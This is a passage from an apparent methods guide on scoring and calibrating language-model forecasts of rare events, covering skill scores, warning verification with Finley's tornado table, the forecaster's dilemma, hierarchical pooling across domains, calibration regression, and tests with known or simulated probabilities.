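Against a reference of 10%, even Carla appears skilful on both measures. Ben's Brier skill against the correct rate is only 5%, although he picks out countries where crises are eleven times as frequent as elsewhere. Low Brier skill on rare events is therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts contain little information. References of 0.5% and 2% also get almost the same Brier score but clearly different logarithmic scores.

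The reference rate is an estimate. If it comes from four crises in 200 past country-years, the estimate is 2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. Ben beats the reference at every rate in that range. Carla's logarithmic skill is negative at 2% and slightly positive at both ends, so we can't tell from the historical record whether she beats the base rate. To include this uncertainty, the evaluator can draw many base rates from a distribution based on the historical record. For each draw, they resample the test questions, keeping related ones together, and recalculate the skill score. They should report the spread of these scores alongside the average.

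The evaluator should set the reference forecast for the skill score from earlier data, not from the frequency of events in the test, which no forecaster could have known in advance. If no events happen, a reference based on that frequency would also be a perfect forecast of zero, and computing the skill score would require dividing by zero.

Using one reference for questions of very different kinds creates the opposite problem. Suppose half the questions have a base rate of 0.1% and half have one of 10%. A model that forecasts each group's base rate for every question in it has a Brier skill of about 5% when the reference is the overall average of 5.05%. That equals Ben's skill for finding the endangered countries. With a separate reference for each group, the model's skill would be zero.

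### Warnings and Finley's tornadoes

Some users need a warning instead of a probability. The evaluator then counts hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. The classic example is a set of tornado forecasts that John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

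Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, an accuracy of 96.6%. Critics soon noticed that he could have reached 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. But his forecasts did show skill. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) points out that his 100 tornado warnings produced about 15 times as many hits as expected by chance.

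Better measures start from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28/51 or 54.9%. The false-alarm rate F is the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one, 72/2,752 or 2.6%. Two scores combine them:

Peirce score = H − F = 0.52

Extremal dependence index = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H) = 0.72

Both scores are 1 for perfect warnings and close to 0 for random ones. With only 51 tornadoes, the hit rate is uncertain by about ±14 percentage points, so a second decimal place in either score would not be meaningful.

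Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed the index because older scores become uninformative for very rare events. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, had shown that as events get rarer, accuracy approaches 100% for every forecasting system, even a random one. In weather forecasting, hit rates also tend to fall towards zero as events get more extreme, and the Peirce score falls with them. This can give the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events with skill.

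In an invented example, a system issues exactly as many warnings as there are events, and its hit rate is the base rate raised to the power 0.2.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Peirce score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.67 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, the system catches about 1,600 times as many events as random warnings would, but its Peirce score is only 0.16. The index stays near two thirds because it measures how quickly the hit rate falls as events get rarer. Ferro and Stephenson found a similar limit for 6,266 rainfall forecasts at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. According to ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, a symmetric version of the index has been used to check the centre's rainfall forecasts and the UK Met Office's. This version scores 0.75 on Finley's table.

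Ferro and Stephenson say that before calculating the score, the evaluator should adjust the warning threshold until the number of warnings equals the number of events. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, and his table doesn't show which 51 warnings he was most confident about, so the value of 0.72 is only an illustration. The adjustment is easy with a language model's probabilities, but it removes from the score any overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of events, so the evaluator has to report that tendency separately.

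Ebert and Milne come to a different conclusion. They argue that a score for rare and severe events should correct for lucky hits, judge the forecasts against the events that happened and not the other way round, and penalize a miss more than a false alarm. Of the scores they review, only the Peirce score meets all three conditions. They compare two sets of warnings, each with five hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has five false alarms and one miss, and the second has one false alarm and five misses. The two sets have the same accuracy and the same Heidke score, another common measure, but the Peirce score is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

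The choice of score affects when forecasters issue avalanche warnings. One method looks up the most similar past days and issues a warning if avalanches occurred on at least k of them. In data that Ebert and Milne discuss, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 for Switzerland and k = 3 for Scotland, while the Heidke score is highest at k = 3 and k = 5, respectively. Choosing k to maximise accuracy in Switzerland would mean never issuing a warning.

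However, Ebert and Milne's review does not cover the extremal dependence index, which also seems to meet their conditions. The index depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, its value for random warnings is close to zero, and it is also higher for the set with one miss (0.92 versus 0.80). The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize a miss relative to a false alarm. In Finley's table, turning one miss into a hit raises the Peirce score as much as removing 54 false alarms, because there were 54 times as many cases without a tornado as with one. The same change raises the index as much as removing about 15 false alarms.

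Neither number depends on the damage tornadoes cause. A forecaster gets the best Peirce score by issuing a warning whenever the probability exceeds the base rate, which was 1.8% in Finley's case. For an event with a base rate of 0.01%, a probability of 0.02% would be enough to justify a warning under this rule. Ebert and Milne accept that their preferred score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does.

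The Peirce score is a reasonable summary when the event and its base rate are fixed. Its fall for rarer events reflects real failures, since the system in the example misses 84% of the rarest ones. The extremal dependence index is better for comparing a model's warnings across severity thresholds. Neither score measures whether a stated probability is right. In the slides for *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, Ferro (2017) himself advises using proper scores to rank probability forecasts.

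### Scoring only the disasters that happened

People tend to examine forecasts after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) uses this case to introduce the statistical problem that, if forecasts are judged only when a disaster occurs, the best strategy is always to predict one.

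In their simulation, the outcome is partly predictable. The perfect forecaster forecasts the predictable part, while the "extremist" always adds 2.5 standard deviations to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. In the highest 5% of outcomes, it is 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist, so the extremist appears better. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as catastrophes are.

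The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. On the 20 banking crises alone, Carla's average logarithmic score is 2.19 and Ben's is 3.29, so Carla scores better by exaggerating. A forecaster who gave every country a 100% chance of a crisis would have a perfect score of zero.

Giving disasters extra weight has a milder form of the same effect. If an event counts w times as much as a non-event, and the forecaster believes its probability is q, the best forecast p satisfies

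p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should then report 9% if w is 10, and 50% if w is 100. An evaluator can create such a weight by accident. In the sample with three peaceful entries for every war, wars are 97 times as common relative to peace as they are in the full data. Without the correcting weights, a forecaster would score best by multiplying the odds of war by 97.

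Selecting cases by their outcome also distorts calibration checks. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that questions its sales forecasts when the strawberries have sold out by midday. On those days the forecasts will look too low even if they are calibrated. An evaluator who asks after a pandemic which language model gave it the highest probability makes the same mistake, because the comparison leaves out forecasts of pandemics that never came.

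Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast, as a reliability diagram does, instead of by outcome. Proper scores that emphasize the tail exist for forecasts of whole distributions, and they suit tests that cover many severities. On yes-or-no questions, the ordinary logarithmic score already has a strong justification, because the difference between two models' total scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test is better than the likelihood ratio at deciding which of two fully specified forecasts is true. In the first simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests that emphasized the extremes generally did no better than tests with the ordinary logarithmic score.

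### What an error costs the user

A missed disaster usually does more harm than a false alarm. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, notes that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when a miss would do great harm, as with fog at airports, and that scores based on squared errors penalize this harshly. But the forecaster doesn't need to change the probability to allow for that harm, because the user can choose to act at a lower probability.

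Suppose protection costs 1 unit, and a crisis without protection costs L. Protection is worth buying when the probability exceeds 1/L. The evaluator can then score each forecaster by the total bill of a government that follows its forecasts. On the 1,000 banking questions, the bills are:

| Cost of an unprotected crisis | Protect above | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 400 | 280 | 280 |
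| 40 | 2.5% | 800 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a threshold of 5%, Carla's exaggeration costs the government nothing, because it doesn't change which countries the government protects. At 2.5%, it makes the government protect every country and more than doubles the bill. At 0.5%, the government would protect every country whoever's forecasts it used. This measure suits a user with one decision to make, but it can miss serious errors that would matter to a user with a different threshold.

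### A score with an adjustable penalty

A score can penalize understatement heavily and still reward honesty, provided its weights depend on the probability and not on the outcome. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, start from a general formula for the expected penalty under a smooth proper score. If q is the true probability and p is the forecast, the penalty is

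∫ (t − q) × ω(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

The weight ω(t) shows how much an error matters at each level of probability. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier penalty, (p − q)². A weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which grows rapidly near zero, gives the logarithmic penalty. Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss, published in July 2026, uses

ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α)

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the forecast is zero, so the evaluator doesn't need to set a floor on forecasts. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With ε close to zero, tenfold errors compare as follows.

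| α | Penalty for a forecast ten times too low, relative to one ten times too high |
|---|---|
| 0 (as in the Brier score) | 0.01 |
| 1 (close to the logarithmic score for small probabilities) | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.8 |

Parulekar and Liu designed the loss for estimates of how often a language model produces a particular output. They tested it on models with one to four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. An earlier study had estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion random inputs. The rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so their estimated probabilities have a standard error of about 48%.

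The top-ranked estimation method depended on α. With α = 1.5, the paper's own method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. An evaluator who sets α after seeing the results can choose which method wins, so the record published before the test should include α.

The loss is of limited use for forecasts of wars or pandemics, because nobody knows their true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu use the true probability both to calculate each penalty and to make a tenfold error count about equally for events of different rarity. An evaluator could derive an ordinary score from the same weight and apply it to outcomes, but the results would be very unstable for large α. With α = 2 and a tiny ε, the penalty when an event happens would be about ten times as large for a forecast of 0.01% as for one of 0.1%,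 whereas with the logarithmic score it would be only a third larger.

The logarithmic score and a table of expected and observed counts are the best starting point for most tests on rare yes-or-no questions.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models on rare events | Logarithmic score, with rare questions scored separately | One event can decide the ranking |
| Rank models on ordinary questions | Brier or logarithmic score | The Brier score barely registers errors below 1% |
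| Check calibration | Expected and observed counts, reliability diagram with consistency bands | Bands that reach zero can't reveal exaggeration |
| Show what a model adds to the base rate | Logarithmic skill score | The reference rate is uncertain and can decide the result |
| Judge warnings about one kind of event | Hit rate, false-alarm rate and Peirce score | The weight on misses comes from the base rate, not from the damage |
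| Compare warnings across severity thresholds | Extremal dependence index | Requires as many warnings as events, and ignores calibration |
| Serve one user's decision | Total cost at that user's threshold | Can hide errors that matter at other thresholds |
| Compare estimates with known probabilities | Shifted-Power Bregman loss | The choice of α can change the winner |

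## Pool scarce outcomes with a hierarchical model

Rare-event questions usually cover several domains, such as coups, epidemics and banking crises, and most of these domains will produce few events or none. Separate analysis estimates the model's error in each domain from that domain's outcomes alone. Complete pooling combines all the outcomes and estimates a single error. Partial pooling estimates the errors for all domains together and pulls the estimates for domains with little data towards the overall average.

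Like any test on a total count, complete pooling can miss errors that cancel. Suppose a model's forecasts imply 12 banking crises and 4 coups, but 4 crises and 12 coups happen. Both totals are 16, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1, although the model overstates the risk of crises threefold and understates the risk of coups threefold. If its forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, there would be a 0.8% chance of 4 or fewer crises and a 0.09% chance of 12 or more coups.

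A model can be miscalibrated in opposite directions on different sources of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system tested on ForecastBench. The system's underlying model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics.

Analyzing each domain separately would reveal such errors if every domain had a dozen events. But when only 0.5 events are expected, two or more events, at least four times the expected number, would still occur 9% of the time if the forecasts were right.

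### A worked example

Let θ be the value that the observed-to-expected ratio in a domain would approach with unlimited questions. A calibrated model has θ = 1, and a model that understates the risk by half has θ = 2. The observed count O follows a Poisson distribution with mean θE, where E is the expected count.

The evaluator also needs a prior for θ. A gamma distribution is convenient because it covers only positive numbers and combines easily with Poisson counts. Gamma(2, 2) has a mean of 1 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.12 and 2.8. Up to a constant, multiplying the prior by the Poisson likelihood gives

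θ^(2 − 1) e^(−2θ) × θ^O e^(−Eθ) = θ^(2 + O − 1) e^(−(2 + E)θ)

The posterior is also a gamma distribution, Gamma(2 + O, 2 + E), with mean (2 + O)/(2 + E). The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record with two events expected and two observed. An invented test with three domains gives these results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Domain | Expected | Observed | Raw ratio | Pooled ratio |
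|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups | 0.5 | 2 | 4 (0.48 to 14.4) | 1.6 (0.44 to 3.5) |
| Banking crises | 6 | 9 | 1.5 (0.69 to 2.8) | 1.38 (0.69 to 2.3) |
| Large epidemics | 0.2 | 0 | 0 (0 to 18.4) | 0.91 (0.11 to 2.5) |

The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the raw ratio and the prior mean of 1, and the raw ratio has a weight of E/(E + 2). That weight is 20% for coups, 75% for banking crises and 9% for epidemics.

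All three intervals include 1, so no domain shows miscalibration by itself. The probability that the model understates the risk is 76% for coups and 82% for banking crises, compared with 41% under the prior. Coups have the higher estimate, but the evidence that the model understates the risk at all is stronger for banking crises because they have more data.

The calculation treats events as independent. If they share causes, a rough correction is to divide both counts by the design effect, as with the effective sample size. With a design effect of 2.8, the estimate for banking crises falls from 1.38 to 1.26.

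### Which conclusions come from the prior

Gamma(2, 2) was an arbitrary choice. The next table adds a weaker prior and a stronger one, both also with a mean of 1.

| Domain | Gamma(0.5, 0.5) | Gamma(2, 2) | Gamma(20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups | 2.5 (0.42 to 6.4) | 1.6 (0.44 to 3.5) | 1.07 (0.67 to 1.57) |
| Banking crises | 1.46 (0.69 to 2.5) | 1.38 (0.69 to 2.3) | 1.12 (0.75 to 1.56) |
| Large epidemics | 0.71 (0.0007 to 3.6) | 0.91 (0.11 to 2.5) | 0.99 (0.60 to 1.47) |

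The estimate for banking crises changes moderately with the prior. The estimate for coups ranges from serious understatement to almost none, so its size depends mainly on the prior. Under a Gamma(a, a) prior, coups look worse than banking crises when a is below 5 and better when a is above 5. For epidemics, the result under each prior is close to that prior.

A full hierarchical model estimates the centre and spread of the ratios from the domains instead of fixing them in advance. Three domains are too few for this. The three counts in the example are only three times as probable under the strong prior as under the weak one, so they provide only weak evidence about how much the domains differ.

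A prior can also nearly rule out the error that the test is meant to find. Gamma(2, 2) gives a tenfold understatement a probability of about 4 in 100 million. If the evaluator thinks tenfold errors are plausible, a lognormal prior with 95% of its probability between 0.1 and 10 is more suitable. This prior raises the estimate for coups to 2.8.

The evaluator should therefore publish the prior in advance, along with a weaker and a stronger prior as alternatives. Ideally, the main prior should be based on similar models' earlier forecasts.

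### Nuclear components that seldom fail

Nuclear risk analysts apply the same calculation to pumps, valves and generators. One common choice is the Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for expressing ignorance. For a failure rate, it gives the estimate

(failures + 0.5) / operating time

Suppose a pump has had no failures so far, and 0.2 would be expected at the industry's average rate. The Jeffreys estimate of its failure rate is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 times the industry average. Using the same prior for the epidemic questions, we would estimate that the model's forecasts were 2.5 times too low, even though no epidemic had happened.

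Analysts can avoid this with an industry-wide prior. They fit a distribution to the failure rates of similar components at many plants, then update it with the record of the plant they are assessing. This is partial pooling, with plants in place of forecasting domains. The constrained noninformative prior is a compromise that keeps the industry's average rate but is otherwise as vague as possible. When the failure rate is expressed as a multiple of that average, this prior is Gamma(0.5, 0.5), the weaker prior in the table, so the estimate for the pump is 0.71 times the average.

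The Jeffreys prior uses no data from other plants. An industry-wide prior can make a badly maintained plant look more reliable than it is by pulling its estimate towards the average. It also understates the uncertainty if analysts treat the fitted distribution as exact. The constrained prior has a thin upper tail, which can give it too much influence when data are sparse. With this prior, if the pump had failed three times when 0.2 failures were expected, its estimated failure rate would be 5 times the industry average, although the observed rate is 15 times the average. That reduction is sensible if the failures were bad luck, but it hides much of the problem if the pump is defective.

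### Loan portfolios without defaults

Banks have the same difficulty with very safe borrowers, such as governments and other banks. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes using an upper confidence bound as the estimate of the default probability. Apart from the model of how defaults occur, the method assumes only that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly.

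In their example, 800 borrowers are graded A, B or C, with A the safest. Since grade A's default probability can't be higher than B's or C's, the most cautious assumption is that all three are equal. The bound for A can then use all 800 borrowers. The bound for B uses the 700 in B and C, and the bound for C uses only the 300 in C.

| Grade | Borrowers | 95% bound, no defaults | The same with correlated defaults | 95% bound, three defaults |
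|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.97% |
| B | 400 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 1.10% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 1.57% |

Grade A's 100 borrowers alone would give a bound of 2.95%, so the ranking lowers it by a factor of eight. In the correlated case, a shared economic factor affects all the borrowers, which roughly triples the bounds. In the last column, defaults are independent again, with two in grade B and one in grade C.

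That column shows why some practitioners find the method too cautious. The overall default rate is 0.375% (three of 800 borrowers), but even grade A, which had no defaults, gets an estimate of 0.97%. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the estimates down, for example to match that overall rate, though this removes the margin of caution.

Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, acknowledges the criticism that the method is too conservative. Critics also object to its subjective inputs, such as the confidence level. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the estimate is 0.47% at the 95% level and 0.17% at the 50% level. Tasche proves that, for independent defaults, the bound is also the upper limit of a Bayesian interval whose prior leans slightly towards high default rates, so choosing a confidence bound still involves choosing a prior.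 To avoid choosing a confidence level, Tasche suggests using the mean under a uniform prior, which is about 0.20% in this example. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, nevertheless calls the original method widely used.

An evaluator could treat bands of a language model's stated probabilities as grades. If events are more frequent in higher bands, the lowest band can borrow data from the others. An upper bound gives a bank the safety margin it wants, but it can't detect stated probabilities that are too high, which a calibration test must also do. Pluto and Tasche expect their method to add little to checks of existing estimates, because those estimates would normally be well below the bounds. They also leave open how to tell when the ranking of grades is wrong.

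### Calibration regression

A single ratio for each domain treats forecasts of 0.01% and 5% alike. A calibration regression allows the error to vary with the forecast. If p is the stated probability and r is the true frequency of events given that forecast, the regression for domain j is

ln[r / (1 − r)] = a_j + b_j × ln[p / (1 − p)]

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. The intercept multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, and a = 0.7 roughly doubles them. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%.

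| Stated probability | True frequency if a = 0.7, b = 1 | If a = 0, b = 0.8 | If a = 0, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.40% |
| 0.01% | 0.020% | 0.063% | 0.0016% |

A slope of 0.8 makes little difference at 10%, but at 0.01% it means the model understates the risk sixfold. Correcting forecasts with a fitted line of this kind is called Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues show that some forms of extremising are mathematically equivalent to it. Their own correction sets a = 0 and b = √3.

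A slope that improves one system's forecasts may not improve another's. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same slope, √3, to a different set of forecasts, and their Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

In a hierarchical version, the intercept for domain j and language model m might be

a_jm = α + u_j + v_m

Here α is the overall error, u_j is the domain's departure from it and v_m is the language model's. The u and v values come from separate normal distributions centred on zero, and the regression estimates the spread of each. The slopes can likewise come from a distribution centred near 1. Testing more language models helps to compare them but does not add outcomes. If ten models forecast the same coup, an analysis that treats the ten forecasts as independent will give uncertainty intervals that are far too narrow.

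The slope is especially hard to estimate from rare-event questions. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.5% to 500 questions and 2% to another 500, so about 12 or 13 events happen. The standard error of the slope is about 0.5, so a 95% interval around the true value of 1 would run from about 0 to 2. The regression can estimate the true odds to within a factor of about two at a forecast of 1%, but if it is extrapolated to 0.01%, its estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 150 in either direction.

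The regression should subtract the log-odds of a typical forecast, such as 1%, from the log-odds of every forecast. The intercept then describes the error at 1% instead of at 50%, where there are no data. A prior centred on 1 keeps the slope plausible, but any correction the slope implies for much smaller forecasts comes mainly from the prior.

### When the estimate is infinite

With few events, ordinary logistic regression may have no finite estimate. If every event had a higher forecast than every non-event, a steeper slope always improves the fit, so the estimated slope is infinite. This problem, called separation, occurs in any domain with a single event if that event had the highest forecast. In a domain with no events, the intercept goes to minus infinity. The epidemic domain, with an expected count of 0.2, would have no events 82% of the time even if the model were calibrated.

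Penalised estimation solves this by penalising coefficients far from a chosen value, which has the same effect as a prior. A popular version, Firth's method, uses the Jeffreys prior. When the regression has only an intercept, this amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event. With no events in 100 questions, the estimated frequency is 0.5/101, or 0.5%. If the language model had stated 0.2% each time, the analysis would suggest that it understated the risk by a factor of 2.5, even though no event occurred. For a calibration test it is better to penalise departures from a = 0 and b = 1, so that a domain without data keeps the model's own forecasts.

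Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling combines a shared slope and intercept with a penalised offset for each of ForecastBench's nine sources. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, it improved the Brier Index by 0.98 points when the system also had access to market prices, compared with 0.72 for ordinary Platt scaling. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hierarchical method produced no clear overall gain.

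These results provide little evidence about rare events. Murphy's system raises any forecast below 2% to 2% when it submits a run, so the regression had almost no information about smaller probabilities. Each offset also applies to a whole source. ForecastBench's two kinds of conflict question have very different base rates, 23% for any increase and about zero for tenfold surges, so using one offset for both could again hide errors in opposite directions.

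### Partial pooling in AI evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework for partial pooling, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and illustrates it with tests of capabilities. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Complete pooling would give an overall rate of about 78%, because there are over five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains' rates.

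Luettgau and colleagues present the framework as reliable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but that claim concerns tests on which models often succeed. With 20 questions about events that each have a 0.1% probability, there is a 98% chance that none of the events occurs. The result would then depend on the other domains and the prior.

The priors in their examples also need changing for rare events. Under one of them, the expected spread between domains is around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, so odds typically differ by only about 10%. With more than a thousand questions in each domain, the data easily outweigh this prior. In the gamma-Poisson example, a spread of 0.1 corresponds roughly to Gamma(100, 100), which would reduce the ratio of 4 for coups to 1.01. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior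 and checks whether they are plausible. For rare events, the simulation should show how often the prior produces errors as large as those the test is meant to detect.

In another example, AI models tested on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, tended to either pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt. A beta-binomial statistical model, which lets each task have its own success probability, fitted these results better than one that assumed the same probability for all tasks. Forecasting tests need similar flexibility when events cluster within a region or a crisis.

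*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist toolkit for small AI evaluations, although it accepts that Bayesian inference has advantages in small samples.

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator pools information across individual questions instead of across a few fixed domains. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained the calibrator, a one-billion-parameter language model, to read a question and another model's forecast. It outputs a distribution over the event's probability, built from five beta distributions. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures the uncertainty about that forecast.

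The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide this distribution should be. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same logarithmic score whether or not the event happens, although the first is much wider. So Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of market prices over time on Polymarket.

They then tested it on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that supplied none of the training data. The table compares the method with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes. ECE is expected calibration error, in percentage points.

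| Forecasts | Qwen3-32B, Brier | Qwen3-32B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, Brier | Qwen3-8B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.238 | 9.7 | 0.258 | 11.6 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 14.8 | 0.258 | 14.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.244 | 14.1 | 0.258 | 15.2 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.228 | 5.9 | 0.235 | 6.1 |

The two standard corrections improved calibration on Metaculus and Polymarket questions but worsened it on Kalshi questions. Access to the question text may have helped the calibrator adapt, but its Brier scores are still only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

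The study is weak evidence about very small probabilities. Dai and colleagues constrained the beta distributions to discourage extreme forecasts, and the human forecasts came in 100-bin histograms, which are too coarse to separate 0.9% from 0.01%. They also left out questions with little trading or forecasting activity. Their version of Platt scaling uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so it would normally correct forecasts of 0.01% and 1% to almost the same value. Its failure on Kalshi therefore doesn't show how the log-odds version would have done.

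### Do the domains belong together?

Partial pooling assumes that the domains are exchangeable. This means the model's error can differ between domains, but before seeing the outcomes, the evaluator has no reason to expect it to be larger or in a different direction in any particular domain.

Evaluators often know of relevant differences between domains. A model's training data may include daily news about one domain and almost nothing about another, or one domain may have a much higher severity threshold. The evaluator can add such a difference to the regression as an explanatory variable and assume only that the domains are exchangeable after accounting for it. With few domains, the regression can support only one or two such variables. Deciding whether an unprecedented event belongs in the pool at all is harder, and outcomes from the other domains cannot settle it.

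The evaluator can partly check the assumption by leaving out one domain, fitting the model to the rest, predicting the missing domain's count and comparing it with what happened. If the other domains give Gamma(a, a) for the ratio, the predicted count follows a negative binomial distribution:

chance of k events = [Γ(a + k) / (Γ(a) k!)] × [a / (a + E)]^a × [E / (a + E)]^k

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The distribution is wider than the Poisson because it includes uncertainty about the ratio.

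Suppose nine domains give a Gamma(8, 8) prior for the tenth, cyberattacks on power grids. The forecasts in that domain imply 5 events, but 15 happen. Under this prior, the chance of 15 or more is about 0.5%. Since the evaluator repeats the check for all ten domains, the chance of at least one such surprise is about 4.5%, which is low enough to suggest that cyberattacks don't belong with the others. If the evaluator pooled them anyway, the estimated ratio would be (8 + 15)/(8 + 5), or about 1.8, compared with a raw ratio of 3. Pooling could therefore hide much of a real threefold understatement. The evaluator should look for a cause and report the results with and without pooling.

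The evaluator has to leave whole domains out of the training data. Murphy's calibration test left out one forecast at a time, so the training data could still include other forecasts on the same question, and he warns that the results may be optimistic. Leaving out one question at a time has a similar weakness, because the regression can still learn a domain's error from its other questions.

The check is also weakest in domains with few expected events, where pooling matters most. If the model's forecasts imply 0.2 expected events in a domain but understate the risk threefold, there is a 55% chance that no event happens. Zero events would fit the prediction from the other domains, and the pooled estimate would be close to 1.

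## Test where the true distribution is known or many severities are observed

Pooling can't add events, but an evaluator can get more evidence about a model's small probabilities without waiting for disasters. They can set problems whose answers can be calculated, simulate worlds in which disasters happen often, or use historical series in which a quantity takes many values, so that moderate peaks help estimate how likely extreme ones are.

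### Problems with calculable probabilities

Telling a probability of 0.01% from 0.02% using outcomes takes about 90,000 questions. If the evaluator can calculate that the right answer is 0.01%, a single question is enough to show that a model's answer of 0.02% is off by a factor of two.

Lotteries and dice provide problems with known probabilities at any level of rarity. The chance of matching six numbers drawn from 49 is 1 in 13,983,816, but a model may have memorized that figure, so it is better to change the rules. The chance of matching seven numbers drawn from 53, for example, is 1 in 154,143,080.

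Reliability problems require more judgement. Suppose each of three backup pumps fails 1% of the time when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if the description includes floods that disable all three pumps and account for 5% of each pump's failures, the probability is about 0.05%, or 500 times as high. A model that simply multiplies the three probabilities leaves out this shared cause.

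Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested 12 models on word problems with known probabilities. In one problem, someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model must complete the sentence with a colour. GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%, although the true probability is just over 50%. Across 165,000 marble problems and 33,600 similar word problems, a rule that always puts 70% on the more numerous option came closer to the true probabilities than any of the models. The order of the options also affected the models' probabilities. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 combinations of numbers.

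These are token probabilities, and a model trained to give the best answer has some reason to put nearly all the probability on the more likely colour. The test gives strong reason not to read small probabilities off a model's tokens, but it is weak evidence about the probabilities a model states when asked. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and no colour in the marble problems has a true probability below 9%. Jhang's Bayes' rule problems are a better template because they ask for a number.

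Today's best models can do the arithmetic in most problems where the true probability can be calculated from the numbers given, so a good result mainly shows that the answer format works and that the model can express probabilities as small as 0.0001%. These problems are therefore useful for choosing an answer format before the real test, but they don't show whether the model can judge a risk without being given the numbers.

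### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, the numbers can be hidden from the model, which instead reads a description of a world and forecasts what will happen in it. The evaluator can then run the simulation forward and get the outcome right away. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The computer plays all sides. The forecaster gets a report of about 300 lines on the state of the game at turn 60 and its history so far, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. No model can have seen the outcomes in training, and none can find them through web search because the test doesn't provide it.

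The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, such as how many cities a civilization will have, but they come from only 11 games. If outcomes within a game had a correlation of 0.1, all the questions together would carry at most as much information as 110 independent ones.

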